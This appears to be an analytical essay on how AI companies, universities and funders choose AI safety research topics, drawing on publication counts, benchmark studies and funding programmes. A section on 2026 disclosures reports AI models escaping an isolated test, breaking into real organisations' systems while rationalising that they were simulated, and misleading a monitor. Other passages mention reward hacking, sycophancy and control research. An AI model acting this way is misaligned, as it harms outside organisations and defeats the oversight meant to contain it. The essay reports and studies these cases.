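Together, these areas made up 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers, or about 3 and 5 percent without accuracy. Strauss and colleagues, who belong to the AI Disclosures Project and want companies to open their usage data to researchers, emphasise the company figure. The university figure is just as striking, because universities don't sell these models. Companies publish less than universities on some topics, but the gap is small compared with how much both sectors neglect these areas.

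The keyword search could have missed relevant papers and included irrelevant ones. Its medical terms are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it might miss a paper about patients. Its behaviour terms include "addictive" and "persuasion" but not loneliness or emotional dependence. They also include "reward-hacking", which usually means that a model exploits a flaw in its training signal and need not affect people.

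The search also returned papers that have little to do with risk. Only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones counted as safety research. Many of the others may have been about using a model in a bank or a hospital.

The text and the table also differ slightly. The text gives 57 medical papers from universities, while the table has 53. The text describes the university lead on misinformation and medicine as three- to fivefold, but the table's numbers put it at about sixfold. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but differences of two or three papers between rows are not meaningful.

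### Do companies put more of their research into safety?

By the fractional count, safety made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The rows labelled "All Generative AI" add up to 8,261 papers instead of the published total of 9,439. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers, so those rows evidently leave them out. Adding them back gives 255 safety papers out of 1,527 for companies (nearly 17 percent) and 438 out of 3,578 for universities (still 12 percent).

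A high share of safety papers counts in a company's favour, but it can overstate how much of the company's research is on safety, because companies have commercial reasons to keep other research secret. If a company completes 200 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 16 of the safety projects and 84 of the others, safety makes up 16 percent of its papers but only 10 percent of its work. At a university that published everything, the two percentages would be the same.

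For *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke had a language model judge from titles whether 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind publications were about safety. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where a lot of its safety work appears. The fall at Anthropic may therefore reflect where the company posts its research more than how much safety research it does.

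### Eighty papers on large-scale risks

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams surveyed technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched arXiv for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them by hand, using a language model as a check.

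| Approach | Papers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge an answer |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities |
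| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Measure and reduce a model's attempts to gain resources or control |
| Honest AI | 3 | Make a model report accurately what it has learned |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find new kinds of AI that are safer in principle, for example through mathematical proof |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Build a model with a fault such as deceptiveness in order to study the fault |
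| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the damage a model could do if it worked against its developer |

The first four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. The human feedback category includes both well-established training methods and speculative ones, such as having two models debate while a person judges.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is misleading. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and related behaviour among several AI agents. Delaney and colleagues explain that their search missed such papers because some had a first author from outside DeepMind, some were not linked on DeepMind's website, and some did not have the right keywords in their titles.

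The count for control was zero for a different reason, which is that companies had hardly had time to take up the idea under that name. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that used the term in this sense.

The counts are so small that a single paper can make a neglected topic look active. The first version also left out relevant papers because of an error in the team's code. The team corrected this in September 2024 but seems to have missed a figure in the text, which still gives Anthropic's share as 12 of "17" interpretability papers, although the table lists 19.

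Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on reducing the risks of systems already in use. Their count therefore shows which laboratory methods the three companies preferred, but not whether they neglected research on deployed systems.

### Research on ethics and social effects

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) is a much broader study. Ahmed, Das and colleagues define "responsible AI" as research on the ethical and social implications of AI. They gathered 679,919 peer-reviewed papers of every kind from 1,771 companies that held an AI patent, and about 5.3 million from 100 leading universities, all published between 2010 and 2022. They then used software trained on papers from three responsible-AI conferences to find the papers on responsible AI.

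Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5 percent had published at least one paper on responsible AI. Such papers made up a smaller share of AI research at the 100 most active companies than at the universities. But the companies differed widely, and IBM, Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates comparable to those of elite universities.

The team also compared company participation at ten mainstream AI conferences and three conferences on responsible AI from 2018 to 2022. The share of papers with a company author rose from 29 to 37 percent at the mainstream conferences and stayed between about 20 and 23 percent at the responsible-AI conferences, although half of the 50 most cited papers at the latter had a company author. More than 250 companies took part in each mainstream conference, compared with 33, 28 and six at the others, but these counts are a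 less useful comparison because the mainstream conferences had 63,526 papers and the others had 851.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 391 abstracts written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by academics. Company papers leaned towards explaining a model's decisions, making models more accurate and measuring algorithmic fairness. Academics wrote more about human rights, environmental costs, accountability and the effects on society. Both groups studied privacy. Because a small sample can look narrow just from its size, the team repeated the analysis with only 400 academic papers and got similar results.

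On fairness, this seems to conflict with the finding that bias research in generative AI comes mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies lost interest in bias after 2022. They may be right, but the two samples are too different to show a decline on their own. Ahmed and colleagues included IBM and hundreds of other companies that Strauss and colleagues did not study, and covered older kinds of AI, such as programs that score loan applications.

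### Work that does not appear in the counts

When a company releases a model, it usually also publishes a *system card* or similar document describing the model and how it was tested. Strauss and colleagues did not count OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, so a company could test every new model for persuasion and still appear to have published nothing on the subject.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports a keyword search of developers' documents on the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek models from 2022 to 2025. Developers addressed discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and also paid wide attention to factual accuracy and to violent, sexual or illegal content. Cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons received more attention in the last two years. Addiction and *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through relying on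 AI, rarely came up.

A keyword shows only that a developer mentioned a subject, whether in a careful experiment or in a sentence of reassurance. Test results would be more useful, but Stanford HAI reports that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that transparency about large general-purpose models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

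Other work stays inside the company. Employees can read records of how people use a model, what goes wrong and which safeguards fail, and they may fix a problem without publishing the work. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers, from companies and universities together, on moderating or filtering what models produce, although companies clearly do both. They also found that Google DeepMind published far less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The drop fits the later accounts of stricter publication rules, so a falling count could reflect secrecy as easily as a loss of interest.

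### What has changed since early 2025

No newer count appears to sort each company's safety papers by topic. The closest substitute is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which counts safety papers across the whole field. Silva used language models to identify 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

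Interpretability (761 papers), attacking models to find their weaknesses (422) and alignment training (398) made up 72 percent of these safety papers. Multi-agent safety had 19 papers, monitoring had 18, model organisms had three and control had two. Only 0.8 percent of the safety papers drew on systems in use.

Silva does not separate company authors from academics. The last figure would also be higher if papers on discrimination, privacy and other social harms had counted as safety rather than ethics. Of those ethics papers, 4.8 percent drew on systems in use, but the share for safety and ethics papers together is still only about 3 percent. Post-deployment research was therefore still rare across the field at the end of 2025.

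The next table sets the company counts beside this later evidence, which comes partly from conferences and partly from companies' own publications.

| Topic | Company papers up to early 2025 | Later or broader evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and human feedback | Common | Common at conferences to 2025 |
| Interpretability | Common | The largest safety topic at conferences |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Fairly common | Rare at conferences, but more prominent in companies' model documents |
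| Invented facts | More common than in university papers | Widely covered in model documents |
| Bias | Rare in generative AI | Regularly covered in model documents |
| Model organisms | One paper | Further work on Anthropic's alignment blog |
| Emotional reliance | None found | A large trial involving OpenAI |
| Monitoring of use | Very rare | Company reports on ordinary use and on misuse |
| Deskilling | Not counted separately | No papers at the main technical conferences |
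| Persuasion | Among six papers on behaviour | No newer count |
| Multi-agent safety | Some work at DeepMind, outside the count | Rare at conferences |
| Control | None found | Almost absent from conferences |

The clearest change is in research on emotional reliance. Strauss and colleagues had found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI have since reported on nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard's summary, participants who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Causation could run in either direction, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Still, OpenAI helped produce an unflattering finding on a question that companies had been neglecting.

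In 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found only ten papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 at the main technical conferences. Over the four years they searched, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling. They searched titles and abstracts, so they would have missed papers that used other terms. Psychologists and doctors also often publish elsewhere.

Companies have also begun to say more about how people use their products. A report OpenAI produced with the National Bureau of Economic Research put ChatGPT's users at 700 million by mid-2025. About 70 percent of use was unrelated to work, and practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 78 percent. The report is valuable for deciding what to study, but it describes activity rather than harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard object that it counts cheap replacements for human contact as a benefit to people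 and leaves out what they might lose.

In spring 2025, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware and run networks of fake social media accounts. It also built Clio, a tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy. According to Strauss and colleagues, Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not the businesses that build Claude into other products. A company that relies on such a tool could miss problems that arise only in a customer's product, where the safeguards may differ.

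It is harder to tell whether companies neglect persuasion and multi-agent safety. Companies rank persuasion among the higher risks of their models, and they may have tested for it in work that no count includes, such as system cards or internal research. Conference papers are an equally poor guide to DeepMind's multi-agent research, which Delaney and colleagues had already undercounted. Both topics were rare in company papers up to early 2025, but those papers are too old and cover too little of the companies' work to show that either topic is neglected now.

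## Why companies study some safety questions more than others

Company safety papers mostly cover training models to do what people want, explaining how models work inside, and testing them in the laboratory. This pattern has at least five possible explanations. Several may be true at once, but they predict different things, so individual cases can be evidence for or against each.

| Explanation | How it works | What one would expect to see |
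|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Some safety work improves the product and so pays for itself | Much research on faults that annoy customers, little on harms that leave the product working well |
| Exposure | Findings of harm from a company's own product bring lawsuits and bad publicity | Silence about products people already use |
| Access | Only developers have unreleased models and full records of use | Companies leading wherever research needs either |
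| Belief | Many employees joined because they fear losing control of advanced AI | Work on deception and power-seeking even where it earns nothing |
| Outside demands | Laws and public commitments call for certain tests | Tests that match the listed dangers and accompany each new model |

Strauss and colleagues argue that both legal risk and belief shape which safety questions companies study. Records of use can reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation, and a company that shares them may give evidence to people who want to sue it. By spring 2025, Character.ai, which makes companion chatbots, faced lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm, and AI developers faced nearly 30 suits over copyright. Strauss and colleagues also trace alignment research and safety testing to a philosophy concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Its followers see the danger in the model itself, so they pay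 less attention to the business that sells the model.

Either cause would lead to few papers on harm to users, so we can't tell them apart by counting papers. Universities also published little on everyday risks, though they don't face such lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues reply that the same philosophy spread to universities through a few research centres, but they don't test this. Academics also lack the records, so companies and universities may neglect the same questions for different reasons.

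### Incentives, topic by topic

Delaney and colleagues asked how each of their 11 safety topics would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The next table summarizes their answers, starting with the topics with the most company papers.

| Topic | Effect on the product | Reputation and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Large gain, because models respond better to requests | Fewer offensive or unlawful answers |
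| Interpretability | Indirect gain, possibly large | Impresses recruits more than customers; could help meet rules on explaining decisions, or hasten such rules |
| Robustness | Customers can use AI where mistakes cost more | Fewer embarrassing failures; some uses require high reliability |
| Safety evaluations | Some lessons for building more capable models | Governments increasingly require them; a failed test looks bad |
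| Power-seeking | Possible loss, if limits make models less able to work alone | Little public interest; hard to regulate |
| Honest AI | Large gain, because customers get fewer false answers | More trust; strict rules unlikely soon |
| Safety by design | No gain soon | Little public interest; too speculative to require |
| Unlearning | Little gain | Helps with privacy law and prevents leaks |
| Model organisms | Little gain | May alarm the public, prompt new rules and create liability |
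| Multi-agent safety | Growing gain as AI agents meet one another | Hard to say whose system caused a failure |
| Control | Companies could use models they don't fully trust | Awkward publicity; no relevant rules |

Usefulness explains the popularity of research on human feedback well, but it does not explain why the three companies published only three papers on honesty. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may keep such work to themselves, and some of it was still very theoretical. Some related work may also be counted under a different label, since companies published on invented facts at twice the universities' rate, and customers care about invented facts for the same reason they care about honesty.

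Interpretability is better evidence that companies' beliefs influence what they study. It was the second most popular topic even though its commercial benefits were indirect, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it. Delaney and colleagues think this may reflect Anthropic's values and history. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products under similar laws, so products and laws can't easily explain why Anthropic studied interpretability so much more. Recruitment might explain it, because good interpretability research attracts the technical staff a company wants. But if those recruits care about interpretability because they fear advanced AI, the effects of recruitment and belief are hard to separate.

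Building model organisms, the deliberately faulty models, carries a legal risk, because a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may find it harder to deny negligence later. Anthropic researchers pioneered the method anyway. This is also consistent with the explanation that belief influences which questions companies study, though the method had produced only one of the papers counted.

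Outside demands apply most clearly to safety evaluations. The European Union's AI Act requires them for general-purpose models but left the details to standards bodies, so a company that designs good tests early can influence what counts as passing. The resulting tests may suit how developers work, or they may look rigorous but be easy to pass. All three companies also published their own policies on testing for dangers as models improve. When a company runs a test because its policy requires it, the cause may be whatever led it to adopt the policy, including its employees' beliefs.

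Delaney and colleagues left belief out of their analysis because they could not tell how it would affect the choice of topics, and because they thought companies might become more driven by profit. They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

### A safety method that improved the product

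In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions. After this training, it responds with an answer.

According to Delaney and colleagues, researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Strauss and colleagues credit this kind of applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

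The method's usefulness explains its spread better than its origin, since researchers were working on it in 2017, years before ChatGPT. The early work more likely came from concern about controlling AI. Commercial success then favoured some branches of the research over others. The less developed branches include debate between models, and training a stronger model to imitate a team made up of a person and many copies of a trusted model. Both address the worry that people will be unable to judge answers from models that know more than they do. But they don't improve today's products, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods with quicker and more certain returns. As in industrial selection, this preference can shift the balance of research without anyone changing their mind.

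The method can also reinforce a fault that customers like. People often like being agreed with, so a model trained on their approval may become sycophantic. Strauss and colleagues complain that alignment research overlooked sycophancy, although they also cite Anthropic's work on it.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

If a company's models score better on safety tests simply because they have become more capable, the company can present ordinary product development as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many safety benchmarks allow this.

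They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With no ties, the formula for *n* models is

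Rank correlation = 1 − [6 × sum of squared differences in rank] ÷ [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. For each of the last two models, the ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, which is 0.8, or 80 percent.

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

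| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
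| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −88% |

They concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability and the computing power used in training.

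The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A well-calibrated model that always claims 70 percent confidence scores 0.21. A model that always claims 99 percent confidence but is right 95 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.05 because it makes fewer mistakes. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

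A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with general capability. Patients benefit when a model stops repeating medical myths, even if the company would probably have got that improvement anyway by building a better model. Usefulness explains work on these benchmarks well, but not work on weapons knowledge, which becomes a bigger problem as models improve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is far more knowledgeable than GPT-2 and so could help design weapons when GPT-2 could not. Companies probably study such risks because outsiders demand it, they believe it matters, or they fear a scandal, so exposure can encourage research as well as suppress it.

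Ren and colleagues show that companies have an opportunity to mislead, but not that they intend to. However, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting as a safety result its score on a part of the BBQ bias benchmark that BBQ's creators included only for comparison. The questions in that part can be answered from the text provided, so the score mostly reflects reading ability.

A company could report less bias in a new model after improving only the model's reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right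 answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Three of the researchers worked at Microsoft Research, so this criticism of company practice came partly from inside a company.

Desai and colleagues also found that how a test is scored can predict its results better than its subject does. Most of the ability tests that Ren and colleagues used had fixed answers, as did ETHICS and TruthfulQA, so the similar format may have raised some of the correlations they reported.

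Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the link between a safety benchmark and capability can depend on how researchers score the benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score. Small samples were another problem. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

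### When companies publish bad news about themselves

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious failures by their own models, although their exposure to the consequences gave them reason to keep quiet. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They were running without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed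 the break-in.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. Nearly six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic revised that view and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own written reasoning. Further analysis suggested that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and recklessly kept pursuing their task.

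In the most worrying case, researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran the model, Claude Mythos 5. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, which staff found while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator.

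These disclosures count against a simple version of the exposure explanation, but they weren't purely against Anthropic's interest. A rival had just made a similar announcement, the affected organisations had to be told, and METR was going to examine the records. Silence could have been more damaging than publication. Anthropic also cited the incidents as one reason it supports a coordinated pace of AI development. Still, it published a harsher interpretation than its first one, along with a transcript that outsiders could use to challenge it. Either concern about safety or the prospect of outside scrutiny could explain that decision.

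The case also supports the access explanation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, which no outsider could have done without its help. But outsiders can also find incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident on 4 August from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

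Anthropic also acknowledged that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal, becomes harder to reduce as models advance. A company may study this fault because it believes safety matters, but it also has a commercial reason, since customers don't want a model that earns a good score without doing the work. It takes more candour for a company to publish findings that chatbots harm people even when they work as intended. OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab on loneliness and emotional dependence is the clearest example, but one example can't show how many similar studies companies avoided or withheld.

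### Who should measure how fast AI is advancing?

Companies have an especially direct interest in research on how fast they should develop AI. Anthropic wants the pace to be coordinated and verifiable, so that safety research has time to keep up with the models. Companies could hardly verify such an agreement without a shared measure of model capability. One possible measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text.

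A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, so lower is better. If the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

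Perplexity is simple to calculate, but it doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became much more capable.

A company could make that objection sincerely and still gain from it. Any limit affects the company closest to it first, so each company has a reason to prefer a measure on which its rivals look more advanced. Outsiders therefore need to test the possible measures on the most capable models, including unreleased ones, which requires the companies' permission.

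### Do other researchers trust company evidence?

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to learn why the field does so little research with human participants. Some interviewees also discussed companies.

Three interviewees questioned the rigour or neutrality of company research. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, said companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and thought people trust companies too readily because they employ the best scientists. Two interviewees, including the only one who worked in industry, worried about the influence of commercially motivated organisations. Interviewees also valued companies' data and talent, and one wanted companies to work more like academics instead of relying on internal tests.

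These comments don't show how common distrust is. The survey questions were about research methods and obstacles, not trust in companies. Most participants were academics, and the researchers recruited mainly through one conference. People who agreed to an interview were also probably more interested than most in studies of human participants.

The survey provides more evidence on a sixth explanation, that research on people is slow and expensive. Participants rated lack of time and lack of money as their biggest obstacles, at 2.6 and 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. One interviewee estimated that a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to give up a study of people using AI that would have cost an estimated $300,000. Technical researchers also saw less advantage in studying people than social researchers did. Cost and training could therefore explain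 much of why universities and companies alike neglect harm to users. Cost is a less convincing explanation for companies that spend billions on computing, though their research teams may still prefer quick experiments.

### Which explanations fit the cases

Usefulness to products is the best-supported explanation, mainly because training with human feedback spread so widely once it improved products. But it doesn't explain why researchers started that work, or why Anthropic invested so heavily in interpretability and pioneered model organisms. The beliefs of the people involved explain these choices better. Lack of access explains why outsiders can't do some studies, but not why companies with detailed records publish so few studies of harm to users.

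The evidence on whether companies avoid research that could bring bad publicity is the hardest to interpret, because a study that a company suppressed or never began leaves no paper to count. The 2026 disclosures show that fear of bad publicity doesn't always prevent disclosure, at least when rivals and outside investigators are also looking. Outside demands clearly encourage testing, but companies' own commitments may come from the same beliefs that lead their staff to study loss of control.

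It is still unclear whether legal exposure, belief or cost best explains the amount of research on harm to users. Policy changes could help distinguish between these explanations. Strauss and colleagues want legal protection for companies that share data on how people use their models. If protected companies began publishing many more studies of harm while similar unprotected companies did not, fear of liability would be the likely reason for their earlier silence. If more money for studies of people led universities to publish many more such studies, cost would be the better explanation there.

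## What governments and foundations pay for in AI safety

The armed services, civilian agencies and charitable foundations fund a good deal of the safety research that companies avoid. The Pentagon pays for research on AI that has to work while an enemy interferes with it, and foundations pay for laboratory research on subjects such as control, on which companies had published almost nothing. Much less of the money seems to go to studying how AI affects ordinary users.

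### DARPA's work on reliable AI

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign that would spend more than $2 billion over several years. The total included existing programmes, and only part of it was for safety. DARPA (2018) listed more robust and secure AI among the aims, but also faster vetting for security clearances. It said that systems which learn from data adapt badly to changing conditions, offer limited guarantees of performance and cannot explain their results. These are safety problems, but DARPA cared about them mainly because they kept the armed services from relying on AI.

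DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, dealt with operators' trust in AI. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs to know when to ignore a neural network's recommendation. DARPA paid 11 teams to build systems that explained their decisions, and the teams tested the explanations on people. In a retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations. But the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough, and could hinder people if they took too much effort to interpret. They helped most when the AI was wrong. Many safety researchers now say they lack the time and money for this kind of study with human participants.

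In 2019 DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. It dealt with adversarial attacks, in which an enemy interferes with an AI system, for example by sticking a printed patch on an object to confuse a camera. The researchers released a public test bed and a set of photographs containing such patches, so that others could test their defences against the same attacks. In 2024 DARPA passed tools from the programme to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The programme made defences easier to compare, but it did not produce a general guarantee of robustness.

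Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017, was about certifying machines that learn. Engineers normally certify an aircraft before it enters service, assuming they know the conditions it will meet, but a neural network may behave unpredictably when its input is unlike its training data. The researchers therefore combined mathematical checks during design with monitors that ran during operation. Boeing's team applied this approach to an aircraft that used a camera to steer itself along a runway, with a monitor to detect when the network's output could no longer be trusted.

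DARPA has continued this research under new names. It announced AI Quantified in 2024 to find mathematical ways to predict when a model will be reliable. SABER, which followed in 2025, is meant to give the Pentagon a team that attacks its own battlefield AI, using methods such as physical tampering and electronic warfare. Researchers in another programme, ASIMOV, are developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous weapon is ready to handle it.

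Some of this work is useful outside the military. Hospitals also need models that can detect when a case is unlike those they learned from, and the research on mathematical assurance adds to a subject on which Delaney and colleagues found only two papers from companies. But DARPA has little reason to study loneliness, lost jobs or copyright. Even its work on trust is mostly about the person operating the system rather than the people the system affects. ASIMOV is a partial exception, although it evaluates machines against the military's own values.

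### Civilian agencies in America and Britain

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) took up a similar problem for civilian uses with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme it ran with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to define what "safe" meant for their system and explain how they would show that it stayed safe, including in conditions its designers had not foreseen. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round.

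Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, after committing an initial £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI. The institute tests companies' models, sometimes before release, and does its own research. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers can therefore restrict a public body's agenda even when the body is independent of companies.

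The institute has done substantial work on how language models persuade people, a subject that companies rarely published on. With university colleagues, its researchers had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models, and measured how far the conversations changed their opinions. Few university groups could pay for an experiment of that size. Training or prompting the models to persuade made them more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

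The institute's Alignment Project gives grants to outside alignment researchers. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and British and Canadian public bodies have also supported it.

OpenAI has less influence over these grants than over its own, because it shares the cost with many others and a public institute runs the programme. But companies can still affect the balance of public research by choosing which programmes to support. They already study alignment, and that research can improve their products, so a public programme on emotional dependence on chatbots would have more trouble raising money from them.

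### American research money in 2026

Overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the news to a House committee in July 2026. Lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in stalled NSF grants and about large gaps between agencies' planned spending for 2026 and what they had allocated. Kratsios said he was not aware of the details, but that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

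The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science, not for research on AI safety. It will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. A chemist could use the money to search for new materials with an AI model, even if nobody has funding to study that model's faults. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Because total research funding is falling, at least some of it may be diverted from other work.

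The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, decide which research gets federal money. Thousands of scientists object, including several Nobel laureates. Kratsios defended the change by pointing to a decline in proposals for groundbreaking work, and promised that NSF would still award grants on merit. Feigenbaum had a similar complaint about reviewers in the 1960s. Licklider could fund projects without peer review then, but he knew the researchers and their subject. A political appointee may know neither, and could easily reject a study of bias in AI because of its topic.

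Grawert (2026), in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding*, calls the cuts arbitrary and warns that they could set American technology back by decades, though this is a forecast from a critic of the administration. The evidence is better on where the affected scientists may turn. Babina and colleagues found that earlier federal cuts were followed by more private funding and less basic research. In AI safety, the private funder could be a company or a wealthy foundation.

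### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has received most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million of that in August. It gave just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI safety received about a third.

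Its largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is eight times the size of NSF's whole safety programme and nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2024.

A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. The money is for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

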